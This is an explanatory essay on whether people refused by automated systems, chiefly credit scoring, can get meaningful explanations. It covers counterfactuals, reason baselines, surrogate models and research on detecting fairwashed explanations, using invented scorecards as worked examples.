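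Some counterfactuals name changes that nobody can make, such as being younger or being white. A varied set helps here too, because it may include something feasible. Designers can also restrict the search to things people can change, but this can hide grounds for complaint. If race weighed heavily in a refusal and the letter lists only income, the applicant may believe she could have changed the result, and she won't see the counterfactual about race that would have best supported a complaint. The "principal reasons" that US credit law requires are closer to what she needs, because they are meant to name the factors that counted most against her. One short list shouldn't be expected both to show applicants what they can change and to give them grounds for complaint.

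Lenders also retrain their models, so the rule may have changed by the time an applicant has raised her income. Wachter and colleagues suggest keeping the old model for that person, or promising by contract to approve her if she meets the stated conditions within a set period. Such a promise would make a counterfactual much more valuable to her, though the lender would bear the cost if the old rule predicted repayment poorly.

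### Doubts about both kinds of explanation

In *Slave to the Algorithm?*, Edwards and Veale (2017) divide explanations into model-centric and subject-centric ones. This largely matches the division between general and case explanations, but their model-centric category covers more than a simplified account of how inputs become outputs. It also includes the developers' intentions, the source of the training data, the model's accuracy and how the developers tested it. A subject-centric explanation starts from one set of inputs. It might state what change would have altered the result, which people in the training data were most like the subject, what kinds of people received similar treatment, or how often the model is wrong about people like the subject.

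Edwards and Veale think subject-centric explanations are possible before a decision as well as after it, because anyone with access to the model could enter a made-up application and ask about the result. This weakens the timing argument for general explanations, provided the lender lets people query its model.

Edwards and Veale consider subject-centric explanations more promising for individuals than model-centric ones. They cite a 1987 experiment by Dianne Berry and Donald Broadbent in which subject-centric explanations helped people far more with a computer-assisted search task, even though both kinds gave the same amount of information. But Edwards and Veale doubt that either kind is the right remedy.

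Explanations of complex models have to simplify, and simplifying discards unusual cases, much as a trend line misses outlying points on a graph. People who ask for explanations may often be unusual cases, since they ask because their results seem wrong to them. Edwards and Veale note a lack of research on whether this happens. The problem is greatest for tools like LIME, which rely on a simpler model. A counterfactual is less vulnerable because the lender can run the altered inputs through the real model and check the result.

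Their other main reason is what they call the "transparency fallacy". Online consent was supposed to give people control over their data, but hardly anyone reads privacy policies and nobody can negotiate them. A right to explanation could become a similar formality, because most people lack the time, money and expertise to use it. Some don't want an explanation anyway. In the case that established Europe's "right to be forgotten", Mr Costeja González wanted Google to remove a link to an old page about a debt he had since repaid, and apparently had no interest in why the page ranked so high.

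In a later paper, *Enslaving the Algorithm* (2018), Edwards and Veale add that explanations often come too late for the people who receive them, and that bias may show up only across many users. They would put more effort into certifying systems, assessing them before deployment, and letting organisations bring complaints on people's behalf. These are good reasons not to rely on explanations alone, but weaker reasons to withhold them. Edwards and Veale accept that an explanation may help someone overturn a refusal of credit.

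### Judging outcomes instead

In *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, the philosopher Elanor Taylor (2023) asks whether automated systems can give people what they want from such a right. Like the defenders of counterfactuals, she holds that naming something that made a difference to an event can at least partly explain it. Sometimes this is enough. A mortgage applicant who learns that her short loan history led to the refusal knows what to work on. But to judge whether the refusal was fair, she needs to know why loan history made a difference. It might be a sign of responsible borrowing, or it might count only because it goes along with being well off. Taylor argues that the applicant is now asking for the kind of reason people have for their actions, a motive or a justification.

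Taylor therefore raises three challenges. First, it is unclear whether anyone can reliably identify what made the difference in a complex system's decision. Second, it may make no more sense to ask a machine for its reasons than to ask a cloud why it rained. Third, explanations this thorough would require far more openness than anyone demanded of bank managers, so supporters of the right would have to show that the benefits justify the burden.

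Taylor would therefore judge automated decisions by their outcomes. In her view, a system that consistently favours the rich or hampers social mobility warrants a response, without an inquiry into how it reached its decisions. She concedes that it is unclear how well this would serve fairness and individual autonomy.

A defender of case explanations can answer the first challenge with the law school example, in which a search found what made the difference without anyone interpreting the network's 941 weights. This approach won't work everywhere. Wachter and colleagues thought images needed more research, and Edwards and Veale mention LinkedIn's claim to hold over 100,000 variables on each user. Many of these are probably as obscure as how long someone takes to click, and a counterfactual about one of them could be accurate but useless.

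A scorecard has no reasons, but the lender's staff had reasons for choosing what to predict and which data to use. Taylor objects that organisations usually keep such reasons hidden. Yet a right to explanation could require them to disclose those reasons, so secrecy is a weak argument against such a right. Her objection is stronger where developers let the training process choose among thousands of inputs and had no view about any particular one. Even there, it mainly affects people who want to contest the rule. Ana can correct a false record or reduce her credit use without knowing why either matters to the lender.

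The burden also depends on what the right requires. A counterfactual takes much less work to produce than a full account of a bank's motives, and it would often be enough for someone who plans to apply again.

Large-scale statistical analysis of outcomes is probably better at uncovering systematic discrimination than explanations of individual decisions are, as Wachter and colleagues agree. But a lender's decisions could look fair across 10,000 applicants even if Ana's file contained another customer's missed payment, and the statistics wouldn't help her find that error.

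## Can the reasons for one case be worked out from the general logic?

If the lender publishes Rule A in full, Ana can add up her own score, see that 50 is less than 60, and work out that she would have got the loan without the missed payment. She then has an explanation of her case without asking for one. Selbst and Powles (2017), in *Meaningful information and the right to explanation*, argue that most automated decisions can be explained this way. They were replying to Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi, who had treated explaining a system and explaining a decision as separate, so that a law could require one without the other.

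### The argument from determinism

Selbst and Powles note that a trained machine learning model is generally deterministic, meaning that the same inputs give the same output unless someone changes the model. This can be true even if chance played a part in training or the output is a probability, such as a 12% risk of default. They conclude that in many systems "a complete system-level explanation tells you everything about specific cases", provided the reader also has the input data.

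Wachter and colleagues also counted "case-specific decision rules" among the things that explain a specific decision. Selbst and Powles reply that no such rules exist, because the model's rules determine the outcome of every case.

The timing argument has a similar problem. A lender has to put an applicant's data through the model before it can announce a decision, so it could explain the result before announcing it. An applicant could even run her own data through the model, although the lender would probably have to disclose the whole model, which trade secrecy might prevent.

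Selbst and Powles also argue from the word "meaningful", which the GDPR uses to describe the information people should get about the logic of a decision. They take information to be meaningful if it helps a person exercise her rights, for instance by showing whether she has a discrimination claim. They find it hard to construct a general explanation that passes this test but leaves her uninformed about her own case. A bare list of inputs allows some checking for errors but is "not much of an explanation". Someone who can follow a decision tree can also follow it to her own result. Figures for the average importance of each input explain a good deal to a typical applicant but "nothing at all to outliers", so they aren't meaningful for outliers.

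This part of the argument sets a standard for general explanations but doesn't show that the explanations people receive meet it. Neither side in the dispute thinks that the GDPR requires a complete account of a system, so most applicants will get a less complete explanation than Rule A. Even if the system is deterministic, that doesn't guarantee that they can work out the reasons for their own cases from such an explanation.

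### What the inference requires

Ana can work out the reasons for her refusal from Rule A only if she has a complete account of the rule, the inputs the lender used, and the means to do the calculation. The procedure must also involve no randomness, and the published rule must be the one the lender actually uses.

*Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) states that when a system applies rules written by people, anyone can reconstruct a decision from the rules and the data, but only if the operator logged the data at the time. Ana's credit use, for example, changes whenever she pays a bill. If she looks it up a month later and finds 8%, she will calculate a score of 61 and wrongly conclude that the lender should have approved her.

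A mismatch can also be useful. If the missed payment in her file belongs to another customer, Ana will calculate 75 and expect a loan. She can then tell from the refusal that something has gone wrong, but not whether the error is in her record or in the lender's software.

Selbst and Powles qualify their claim about chance with "generally", and a footnote concedes that someone might one day find a use for randomised outputs. Researchers now study such systems. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025), for example, includes decision-makers who draw a rule from a mixture of several, and applicants who consider a set of rules that might be in use. Language models, which usually pick each word at random from a weighted list, have also made randomness much more common than it was in 2017.

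Selbst and Powles don't think the two kinds of explanation would differ even if the system used randomness. In their view, if the system sets the odds and then rolls a virtual die, the odds are all there is to explain. That seems right when the die determines the outcome directly, but less so when it determines something earlier in the process. Suppose the lender tosses a coin for each applicant to set the threshold at either 50 or 60. The general account would include the coin toss, but Ana wouldn't learn from it that her threshold was 60, or that her score of 50 would have been enough with the other threshold. She would want to know this, because she could apply again. The toss is in effect one more input, and the lender would have to log it with the others.

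Ana can apply Rule A by hand in a minute. For a model with millions of internal values, she would need software, which would return a score without showing which inputs had mattered.

### What a partial description leaves open

The condition that most often fails is completeness. Take the description of Rule A by direction and ranking, which puts credit use first, income second and payment history third. Many different rules fit this description. In general, for a description D:

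R(D) = the set of all rules of which D is true

A reader can be certain of something about her case only if it holds under every rule in R(D), the set of rules the description leaves possible. An empty description leaves every possible rule in the set, so she can work out nothing. Each further disclosure removes some rules, and a complete account leaves only one, from which she can work out everything.

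Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Strategic Classification*, use the same idea to study applicants who adapt to a rule they only partly know. In their model, the decision-maker announces a set of rules that must include the true one. They show how familiar disclosures correspond to such sets when the rule compares a weighted sum of the inputs with a threshold. Revealing one weight narrows the set to rules with that weight. Naming the most important inputs narrows it to rules where those inputs have the largest weights, and promising to ignore race narrows it to rules where race has zero weight.

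Here is a second invented scorecard, Rule B, which fits the same description as Rule A:

score = 40
+ 25 if the applicant has never missed a payment
− 1 for each percentage point of the credit limit in use above 40%
+ 0.5 for each 1,000 euros of yearly income, counted up to 60,000 euros

Under Rule B the lender approves anyone who scores 70 or more. Credit use can move a score by up to 60 points, income by up to 30 and payment history by up to 25, so the three factors rank in the same order as under Rule A. Each factor also moves the score in the same direction as under Rule A, although changes in credit use below 40% make no difference. Under Rule A, changes in income above 60,000 euros make no difference either. A lender could describe both rules in the same words.

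Ana fails under both rules, but the rules differ on what would have helped her.

| Ana's application | Rule A (needs 60) | Rule B (needs 70) |
|---|---|---|
| As it stands | 50, refusal | 65, refusal |
| With credit use of 10% | 60, approval | 65, refusal |
| With an income of 60,000 euros | 55, refusal | 70, approval |
| With both changes | 65, approval | 70, approval |
| With no missed payment | 75, approval | 90, approval |

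Under Rule A, no income would be high enough to get her the loan, and under Rule B, no cut in credit use would help. She can't tell from the description which rule applies. If she trusted the ranking and worked on her credit use first, she would waste her effort under Rule B.

Under both rules, she would have got the loan without the missed payment. But she can't rely on this either, because other rules also fit the description. If the lender kept Rule A's points and raised the threshold to 80, the directions and the ranking would stay the same, but a score of 75 would no longer be enough.

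Ana can still draw some conclusions. She knows that the lender refused her, and David has the same payment history and credit use but earns 10,000 euros less. Under any rule with these directions, he can't score higher than she did, so the lender must have refused him too. She can be sure only about people who do no better than she does on any input if all she has is the directions and her own refusal, so she can't conclude anything about Ben, who has never missed a payment.

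Ana can sometimes narrow the set faster by learning other people's results than by reading the lender's description. Carla is like Ana except that she uses 10% of her limit, and Eva is like Ana except that she earns 80,000 euros. Rule A gives Carla 60 points and Eva 55, so Carla gets a loan and Eva doesn't. Rule B gives them 65 and 70, which reverses the outcomes. If Ana hears that Carla got a loan, she can rule out Rule B. She could also rule it out if she got a letter saying that she scored 50 and needed 60.

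People often have to act before they are certain. In the model that Cohen and colleagues propose, each applicant gives a probability to every rule still in the set and chooses the change with the highest value of:

probability of approval after the change − cost of the change

Suppose Ana considers only Rules A and B and thinks them equally likely. Approval adds 1 to the value of her outcome, cutting her credit use subtracts 0.2, and raising her income subtracts 0.4. Cutting credit use alone has an expected value of 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, and raising her income alone has one of 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1. Doing both is her best choice, at 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, even though one of the changes will turn out to be useless. If she knew the rule, she could make only the change that mattered and end up with 0.8 under Rule A or 0.6 under Rule B.

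Cohen and colleagues show that finding the best change among many inputs and many possible rules is intractable in general, though manageable for weighted sums of a few inputs. They also find that a lender can sometimes make more accurate decisions by releasing part of the rule than by releasing all of it, because partial information may help qualified applicants pass without giving unqualified ones enough to do the same. A lender may therefore have a reason other than secrecy to leave Ana unsure.

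### The overall ranking and Ana's ranking

The best possible score under Rule A is 95, for someone who has never missed a payment, uses none of their credit limit and earns at least 60,000 euros. Ana scored 45 points less, losing 25 for payment history, 15 for credit use and 5 for income. The ranking in her case is therefore payment history, credit use, income, while the lender's is credit use, income, payment history.

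The two rankings measure different things. The lender's ranking reflects how much a score could change as each input goes from its best value to its worst. Ana has the worst possible payment history, but her credit use is less than a third of the way to its worst value, and her income is close to the level above which it no longer affects the score. The lender's ranking would be right for someone with a missed payment, no income and a fully used credit limit.

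Selbst and Powles expected general importance figures to fail for outliers. Ana's application is not especially unusual, but the item that counted most in her case still comes last in the general ranking.

### The full rule and "the reason"

If Ana has the whole of Rule A, she can calculate her score and test how any change in her details would affect it. She still can't identify a single reason for her refusal, because the reason depends on the baseline, which is the person or group she is compared with. Her losses of 25, 15 and 5 points come from a comparison with the best possible applicant. She could instead compare herself with Filip, a successful applicant who has never missed a payment, uses 20% of his limit and earns 40,000 euros, or with Carla, who only just passed.

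| Ana compared with | Payment history | Credit use | Income | Total difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The best possible applicant (95 points) | −25 | −15 | −5 | −45 |
| Filip (75 points) | −25 | −5 | +5 | −25 |
| Carla (60 points) | 0 | −10 | 0 | −10 |

Income counts slightly against Ana in the first comparison, but in her favour when the baseline is Filip, who earns less. When the baseline is Carla, who has also missed a payment, Ana's missed payment plays no part and credit use accounts for the whole difference. Rule A determines every number in the table, but not which row the lender should put in the letter.

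Rule A is a sum, so choosing a baseline determines the split between inputs. Many learned rules also contain interactions, which require a further choice about how to divide their effect. Suppose a rule subtracts an extra 10 points only if an applicant has missed a payment and uses more than 25% of their limit. Ana loses those points and Filip doesn't, but neither input causes the loss by itself. If an analyst starts from Filip's figures and swaps in Ana's one at a time, all 10 points go to whichever of the two inputs is changed last. A common solution, the Shapley value, averages the results over every order, which assigns 5 points to each input.

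*Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022) applies this method to loan refusals and discusses several baselines. One is the median, or another typical value, of each input among successful applicants. Another is the nearest point at which this applicant would have got the loan, which suits the applicant but differs from person to person and may be hard to explain to customers. A third is the nearest such point that can be reached by changing a single input. The method works with any of them, and the paper doesn't choose one.

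US regulation also leaves the choice open. In its *Comment for 1002.9*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) lets lenders select reasons by comparing the applicant with people who barely passed or with all applicants, or by any other method that gives similar results.

The choice of comparison group can change the main reason given for a decision. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, simulated credit records, trained a model on them and explained its refusals with Shapley values. They compared each refused applicant with 50 people who had only just passed, chosen either at random or because the model treated them as most similar to the applicant. Switching between these two methods changed the main reason for 32% of the refused applicants, although the model and the applicants' records stayed the same. Replacing the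 trained model with the true risks used in the simulation changed the main reason for only about 7%.

In one of Sudjianto and Burakov's cases, the applicant had a seriously overdue account and was using 53% of a credit limit of about 31,000 dollars. The random group also used 53% of their limits on average, but only about half of them had ever been late with a payment. In the comparison with this group, late payments accounted for 106% of the gap in estimated risk. Better items elsewhere in the record offset the excess, and credit use counted very slightly in the applicant's favour. Everyone in the similar group had been late with a payment, but they used only 27% of their limits on average. In the comparison with them, credit use became the main reason, accounting for 65% of the gap, and late payments fell to 35%. Sudjianto and Burakov picked this case because the change was large, so most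 changes will be smaller.

The argument from determinism has a gap. A complete account of the system's logic, together with the input data, determines the decision and the answer to any precise question about it, such as what would have happened if the applicant's credit use had been 10%. But "Why did you refuse me?" isn't precise enough to have an answer until someone chooses a comparison.

### How hard the reasons are to compute

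Another way to make the question precise, without a baseline, is to look for a set of inputs that settles the outcome. A set settles the outcome if no change in the other inputs can alter the decision while those in the set keep their values. Under Rule A, Ana's payment history and credit use settle her refusal, because with a missed payment and 30% of her limit in use she can't score more than 55, whatever she earns. Under Rule B, her payment history and income settle it, because she can't score more than 65, whatever her credit use.

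Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, studied how much computation it takes to find such sets. They call them "sufficient reasons", meaning inputs that are enough to settle the decision, not changes that would be enough to reverse it. A set is minimal if removing any one input means it no longer settles the outcome. One decision can have several minimal sets. If Ana earned 30,000 euros, her payment history and credit use would settle the refusal under Rule A, and so would her payment history and income. The number of minimal sets can grow rapidly with more inputs. If a rule approves anyone who passes at least 10 of 20 checks, an applicant who passes all 20 has 184,756 minimal sets, because any ten of the checks settle the approval.

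The answer to the general version of the question is a set of inputs that settles the outcome for every possible applicant. Bassan and colleagues prove that there is always exactly one minimal set of this kind. It contains every input that affects the outcome for at least one applicant, so for Rule A it contains all three. Among the levels of disclosure, this set is just the list of inputs.

They compared the two versions for decision trees, for weighted sums with a threshold (Rule A is close to one of these) and for neural networks. In the table below, "easy" means that some method can solve the problem in computing time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of inputs. No method can solve the hard problems that quickly unless some widely believed conjectures in computer science, such as P ≠ NP, are false.

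| Question | Decision trees | Weighted sums | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do these inputs settle the outcome? | Both easy | General version harder | Equally hard |
| How small can a set that settles it be? | Case version harder | General version harder | Case version harder |
| How often does the outcome stay the same if only these inputs stay fixed? | Both easy | Equally hard | Equally hard |
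| Is this input absent from every minimal set? | Case version harder | Equally hard | Case version harder |
| Can changing this input alone alter the outcome? | Both easy | Both easy | General version harder |

A weighted sum is easier to explain for one applicant than in general because multiplying each weight by the applicant's value for that input gives the input's exact contribution. A program can hold the inputs with the largest contributions fixed, one by one, until the others cannot change the result. For a general explanation, it would have to check that no possible applicant is an exception.

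For decision trees, by contrast, the general version is easier. A program looking for the smallest set of inputs in one case may have to search through an enormous number of candidates. In the general version there is only one minimal set, so the program can start with all the inputs and drop each one that makes no difference, and the order doesn't affect the answer. For neural networks, both versions are hard, but the case version is harder because there are so many candidates and even checking one is hard.

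These results suggest that having the complete rule does not always let someone work out the reasons for a case. Running a neural network on Ana's data is quick, but finding the smallest set of inputs that settles her result may take too much computation to be practical. These are worst-case results, however, and the reasons are easy to find for a scorecard with three inputs. Even where the general version of the problem is easier, a general explanation is not a good substitute. The general version is easy for decision trees partly because it only requires identifying the inputs the tree uses, which would tell Ana nothing about her refusal.

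Requiring certainty for every applicant also often puts nearly every input in the set. In *Unifying Formal Explanations*, Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) therefore require only that the set settle the outcome with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The general version of this problem is easy for decision trees if the inputs are independent, and even for neural networks if the probabilities come from a fixed dataset. The case version remains hard in both settings.

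The difference arises because, in the general version, fixing one more input never makes a set less reliable on average, so a program can safely drop inputs one at a time. In a single case, fixing another input can make the set less reliable. Ana's income is fairly good, for example, so fixing it at 50,000 euros may make a refusal less likely than it would be for a random applicant. However, the relaxed general version can have a huge number of minimal sets instead of just one, so someone has to choose among general explanations too.

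In *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations*, Koriche and Bounia fixed the number of inputs and looked for the most informative ones. They measured how likely the model is to treat two applicants alike when the first is chosen at random and the second matches the first on the chosen inputs. Their method finds a nearly optimal set even if it can only query the model. The running time rises steeply with the size of the set, but only moderately with the total number of inputs. For a single case, the corresponding problem is hard for neural networks and even for decision trees.

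One of their tests suggests how much a short general explanation can tell a person. They trained a small neural network on Credit-G, a standard dataset on borrowers with 20 inputs, which they simplified to yes-or-no questions. The best three questions were whether the person had no checking account, whether the loan ran for more than 18 months, and whether their savings were below 100. Two applicants who gave the same answers to all three still got different predictions about 25% of the time, and no other three questions would have lowered that figure. The figure treats the inputs as independent, which they rarely are in real applications, and someone who also knew the usual result for each combination of answers could guess a little better. Still, even the best three questions leave an applicant with a good deal of doubt about her own result.

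## When the general description does not match the system

Everything Ana worked out from Rule A assumed that the lender's description was true. A lender that uses a scorecard can ensure its description is true by publishing the rule itself. For a model with millions of internal values, someone has to write a shorter description, usually by running the model many times and summarising the outputs. That summary may be wrong about some applicants or leave out what they most need to know.

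### What an average can hide

An average-effect chart, also known as a partial dependence plot, shows how a model's output changes on average as one input changes. To draw one for income, an analyst takes a set of real applications, changes the income in all of them to 20,000 euros, runs the model and averages the scores. She then does the same with 30,000 euros, 40,000 euros and so on. For a model f and n applicants:

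average output at income v = (1/n) × the sum, over all applicants, of f(v, the applicant's other inputs)

The chart would be accurate for Rule A, because income counts in the same way for everyone. It would rise by half a point per 1,000 euros and level off at 60,000 euros.

Suppose a more complex model also considers whether applicants have a second bank account. Having one adds 10 points for employees and subtracts 10 for self-employed people, and the lender has equal numbers of each. The average effect is (10 − 10) ÷ 2 = 0, so the chart is flat. Readers would conclude that a second account has no effect, even though having one changes any applicant's score by 10 points.

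One remedy is the individual conditional expectation plot, which draws a separate line for each case, as Kaufman, Endres and colleagues explain in *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025). In this example, half the lines would go up and half would go down. The analyst would still have to discover that employment status separates them, and a chart with thousands of lines is hard to put in a letter.

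Changing one input at a time also creates applicants who are unlikely to exist. If the analyst sets everyone's income to zero, the average includes people with no income who pay a large mortgage every month. The model may have learned nothing about such people, but its outputs for them count equally in the average.

A lender could instead average feature attributions, which measure how much each input contributed to one person's score. A second account adds 10 to an employee's score and subtracts 10 from a self-employed person's, so the average is again zero. Analysts often ignore the signs and average the sizes, which gives 10 and may rank the account among the most important inputs. But the lender still can't tell applicants in general whether a second account helps, because it raises some scores and lowers others. In *GLocalX*, Setzu, Guidotti and colleagues (2021) object that combining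 attributions this way produces "just a set of numbers", which can't reproduce the model's decisions or express its logic as rules.

### Simple models that imitate complex ones

A surrogate model is a simple model fitted to the outputs of a complex one and presented as its explanation. It can give the system's general logic instead of the reasoning in one case, and that general description can also fail to match the system. *Extracting Tree-structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1996) introduced an early example, TREPAN, which turns a neural network into a decision tree.

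TREPAN first asks the network to classify the cases in its training data. It then builds a tree of questions that sorts cases as the network does. Ordinary tree-building programs run short of data near the bottom of the tree, where few cases remain. TREPAN makes up more cases and asks the network about those too, so that it can consider at least 1,000 before choosing each question. To decide which branch to extend next, it calculates:

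priority = share of cases that reach the branch × (1 − fidelity on those cases)

Fidelity is the share of cases in which the explanation's prediction agrees with the system's output. TREPAN stops extending a branch when nearly all its cases have the same outcome, and Craven and Shavlik limited each tree to 15 questions. On four datasets, the trees' fidelity to the networks ranged from 85.7% for recognising a type of DNA sequence to 95.9% for votes in the US Congress.

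Limiting the tree's size keeps it readable but forces it to simplify. TREPAN also invents cases by drawing the value of each input separately, so it may use up questions on people whose combination of values never occurs.

A high fidelity figure can also hide errors concentrated in one group. Suppose a surrogate agrees with a lender's model on 950 of 1,000 applicants, a fidelity of 95%. If 100 of the applicants are self-employed and all 50 errors concern them, fidelity is 100% for everyone else but 50% for the self-employed, which is no better than a coin toss. The lender could still truthfully quote the 95% figure to every applicant, including the self-employed.

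TREPAN's formula would give a branch containing just this group a priority of 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, ahead of a branch with 40% of the cases and 90% fidelity, at 0.04. But a group with one applicant in a hundred and the same 50% fidelity would get only 0.005, and the tree might reach its size limit before splitting that branch. This is an example of Edwards and Veale's worry that simplified explanations fail unusual people.

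Overall fidelity also depends on how varied the decisions are. If a lender refuses 90% of applicants, a surrogate with the single rule "refuse everyone" has a fidelity of 90% but explains nothing.

### Merging case explanations into general rules

GLocalX, the method that Setzu and colleagues propose, builds its general explanation from case explanations. It starts with one if-then rule for each of many individual decisions and then works as follows:

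1. Measure the similarity of each pair of rules, or sets of rules, by dividing the number of cases that both cover by the number that at least one covers.
2. Merge the most similar pair. Where rules predict the same outcome, join them. Where they conflict, cut back the less accurate one.
3. Keep the result only if it improves a score that rewards agreement with the model and penalises complexity. Otherwise, try the next pair.
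4. Repeat until no merger improves the score, then discard all but the most accurate rules.

Joining two rules widens any condition they share until it covers both, and drops any condition that only one of them has. This can turn two true rules into a false one. Suppose Ana's case explanation is "refuse anyone who missed a payment and uses more than 20% of the limit", and another applicant's is "refuse anyone who missed a payment and earns less than 40,000 euros". Under Rule A, each is correct for every applicant it covers. Joining them leaves "refuse anyone who missed a payment", which is wrong about Carla, who missed a payment and got a loan. If people like Carla are rare, the shorter rule could still pass the third step.

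Cutting has the opposite effect. Setzu's *GLocalX and the Local to Global explanation paradigm* gives an example in which a rule for ages 30 to 40 overlaps with one for ages 20 to 35. The first rule keeps its range, and the second shrinks to ages 20 to 30. If the second rule was right about some 32-year-olds, the merged explanation loses that information.

Setzu's summary of the tests, which covered several datasets and types of model, gives these averages:

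| General explanation | Fidelity | Number of rules |
|---|---|---|
| All the case rules together, unmerged | 76.8% | 2,660.2 |
| GLocalX | 85.1% | 8.5 |
| Small decision tree | 85.5% | 29.1 |
| Full decision tree | 87.5% | 1,036.5 |

The unmerged rules do worst, probably because a rule that holds for one applicant and similar people may be wrong about someone different. So a company can't get a good general explanation just by collecting its explanations of individual cases. GLocalX does much better with a handful of rules, but those rules still give the wrong outcome for about one case in seven.

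One of the datasets contains records of defendants scored by COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts whether they will reoffend. For a model trained on these records, GLocalX reduced 1,515 case rules to six, none of which mentions race. Yet Setzu and colleagues found that 70% of the people covered by the rules predicting reoffending were African American, compared with 50% of those covered by the other rules. A general explanation that doesn't mention race is therefore weak evidence that the system treats racial groups alike.

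### Leaving out what people would object to

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, prove that an explanation can name the wrong inputs even when its fidelity is 100%. In their proof, two inputs always have the same value. The model uses the one that people would object to and the explanation uses the other, so the model and the explanation agree in every case. Real inputs rarely match exactly, but several together may nearly reveal a person's race or gender.

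Lakkaraju and Bastani tested how this affects people's trust, using US bail decisions. They first asked 47 law students which of 37 facts about a defendant a model should use. The students most often rejected race and gender, and most often wanted the model to use previous time in jail and previous failures to appear in court. The researchers then deliberately built a model that used race and gender and ignored the two facts the students wanted. They also built three surrogates with nearly equal fidelity. Then 41 of the students each saw either the model itself or one surrogate, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

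| What the students saw | Fidelity | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 100% | 9.1% |
| Surrogate with race, gender and the two wanted facts | 98.9% | 10% |
| Surrogate with none of these four | 97.3% | 70% |
| Surrogate with only the two wanted facts | 98.2% | 88% |

Each group had only about ten people, so the exact percentages mean little, but the gap is too wide to dismiss. The gap arose even though the instructions warned that the explanations showed correlations, not causes. The students' written reasons were also mostly about whether race and gender appeared.

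Lakkaraju and Bastani also let six other students question the model through an interactive tool, for example about how it treated defendants of different races. Only one of the six trusted it. The sample is tiny, but the result suggests that people are harder to mislead when they can choose what to ask. Kaufman and colleagues found a similar pattern with explanations of individual cases in studies of 818 non-experts. The better people understood a biased model, the less they trusted it, largely because they noticed the bias.

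### Fairwashing

Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, gave a name to the practice of making an unfair model look fair, and showed that a company could automate it. They measured unfairness as the difference between two groups' rates of favourable predictions. Their program, LaundryML, searches for short lists of rules that minimise:

(1 − β) × share of disagreements with the model + β × unfairness + λ × number of rules

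Raising β makes the program favour explanations that look fair over ones that match the model. Aïvodji and colleagues generated many lists, kept those less than half as unfair as the model, and picked the one that agreed with the model most often. For a model predicting who earns over 50,000 dollars a year, unfairness between men and women was 0.13, or 13 percentage points. The chosen list agreed with the model in 90.8% of cases, but its unfairness was 0.058. Gender was the second most important input to the model and the least important in the list.

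A model that predicted reoffending was harder to disguise, and fidelity fell to 74.8%. Explaining individual cases did not prevent unfairness from being hidden. LaundryML was tested on every woman in the income data who had received an unfavourable prediction and whose neighbourhood of similar cases showed clear unfairness. For each of them, it found a rule list that gave the same prediction and looked completely fair within that neighbourhood.

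In a follow-up with four datasets, *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (2021), Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues produced surrogates that were less than half as unfair as the models they explained. Their fidelity was above 81% on the hardest dataset and above 96% on the easiest. The surrogates did about as well on people whose data had not been used to make them. An auditor therefore can't expect to expose a manipulated explanation just by testing its overall fidelity on new cases.

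Comparing fidelity between groups works better. Suppose a system approves 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, and the company wants a surrogate that approves 50 of each. The surrogate has to refuse at least 10 men whom the system approved and approve at least 10 women whom it refused. Overall fidelity can still be 90%, but the surrogate's errors lower the approval rate for men and raise it for women.

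In *Washing The Unwashable* (2022), Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues turned this pattern into a test. The test calculates how often the surrogate wrongly approves and wrongly refuses people in each group, and raises an alarm if the two groups' rates differ by more than a set threshold. The auditor needs the decisions people received and a way to query the surrogate, but not access to the company's model.

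They also prove that an imperfect surrogate normally understates an unfair system's bias even if nobody intends it to. Suppose a surrogate built in good faith approves 95% of the people the system approved and 5% of those it refused, in both groups. It approves 59 men and 41 women, a gap of 18 percentage points instead of the system's 20. The threshold has to allow for such unintended differences, which leaves some room for deliberate ones. In one experiment on the COMPAS data, the model's gap was 21.4 percentage points. With a threshold of 0.2, a company that knew about the test could present a surrogate with no gap and escape detection, but with a threshold of 0.1, the smallest gap it could show undetected was 10.7 points.

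Recent work has extended detection without making it certain. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) replicated an attack that hides a model's discrimination from feature-attribution tools, and its quality measure always scored the correct explanations above the manipulated ones. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) tested for companies altering the outputs they show an auditor, and caught the main form of this in 70% of trials. But *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026), reviewing earlier research, accepts that nobody can rule out fairwashing completely.

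In all these experiments, researchers played the dishonest company. The experiments show that fairwashing is feasible and hard to catch, but not how often companies do it.

### Rudin's alternative

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin would avoid these problems by not using such models for important decisions. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she argues that a separate explanation of a complex model can't be completely faithful, because it would then be equivalent to the model and nobody would need the original. If an explanation is right 90% of the time, the people who rely on it can't tell which 10% of cases it gets wrong. A scorecard or a short list of rules doesn't have this problem, because its general explanation is the system itself.

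The obvious objection is that complex models are more accurate. Rudin replies that for data with meaningful inputs, such as credit or criminal records, the difference is often small or absent. One of her examples is a list of three rules about age, sex and earlier offences that predicts rearrest about as well as COMPAS. She also gives a general reason to expect this. Many different models often fit the same data about equally well, and a large collection of them is likely to include one that people can read. (The same abundance helps fairwashers, who can search through many surrogates of similar fidelity for one that looks fair.)

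The evidence on accuracy is mixed. In Craven and Shavlik's tests, neural networks were more accurate than decision trees trained directly on the data in all four areas. The gap was only 3 percentage points for congressional votes, but for heart disease the network was right 84.5% of the time and the standard tree 71%. TREPAN's tree, which had learned from the network, reached 81.8%. If a hospital used that tree in place of the network, its general explanation would be exactly true, but its predictions would be 2.7 percentage points less accurate. Setzu and colleagues similarly suggest that GLocalX's rules could replace the model those rules describe.

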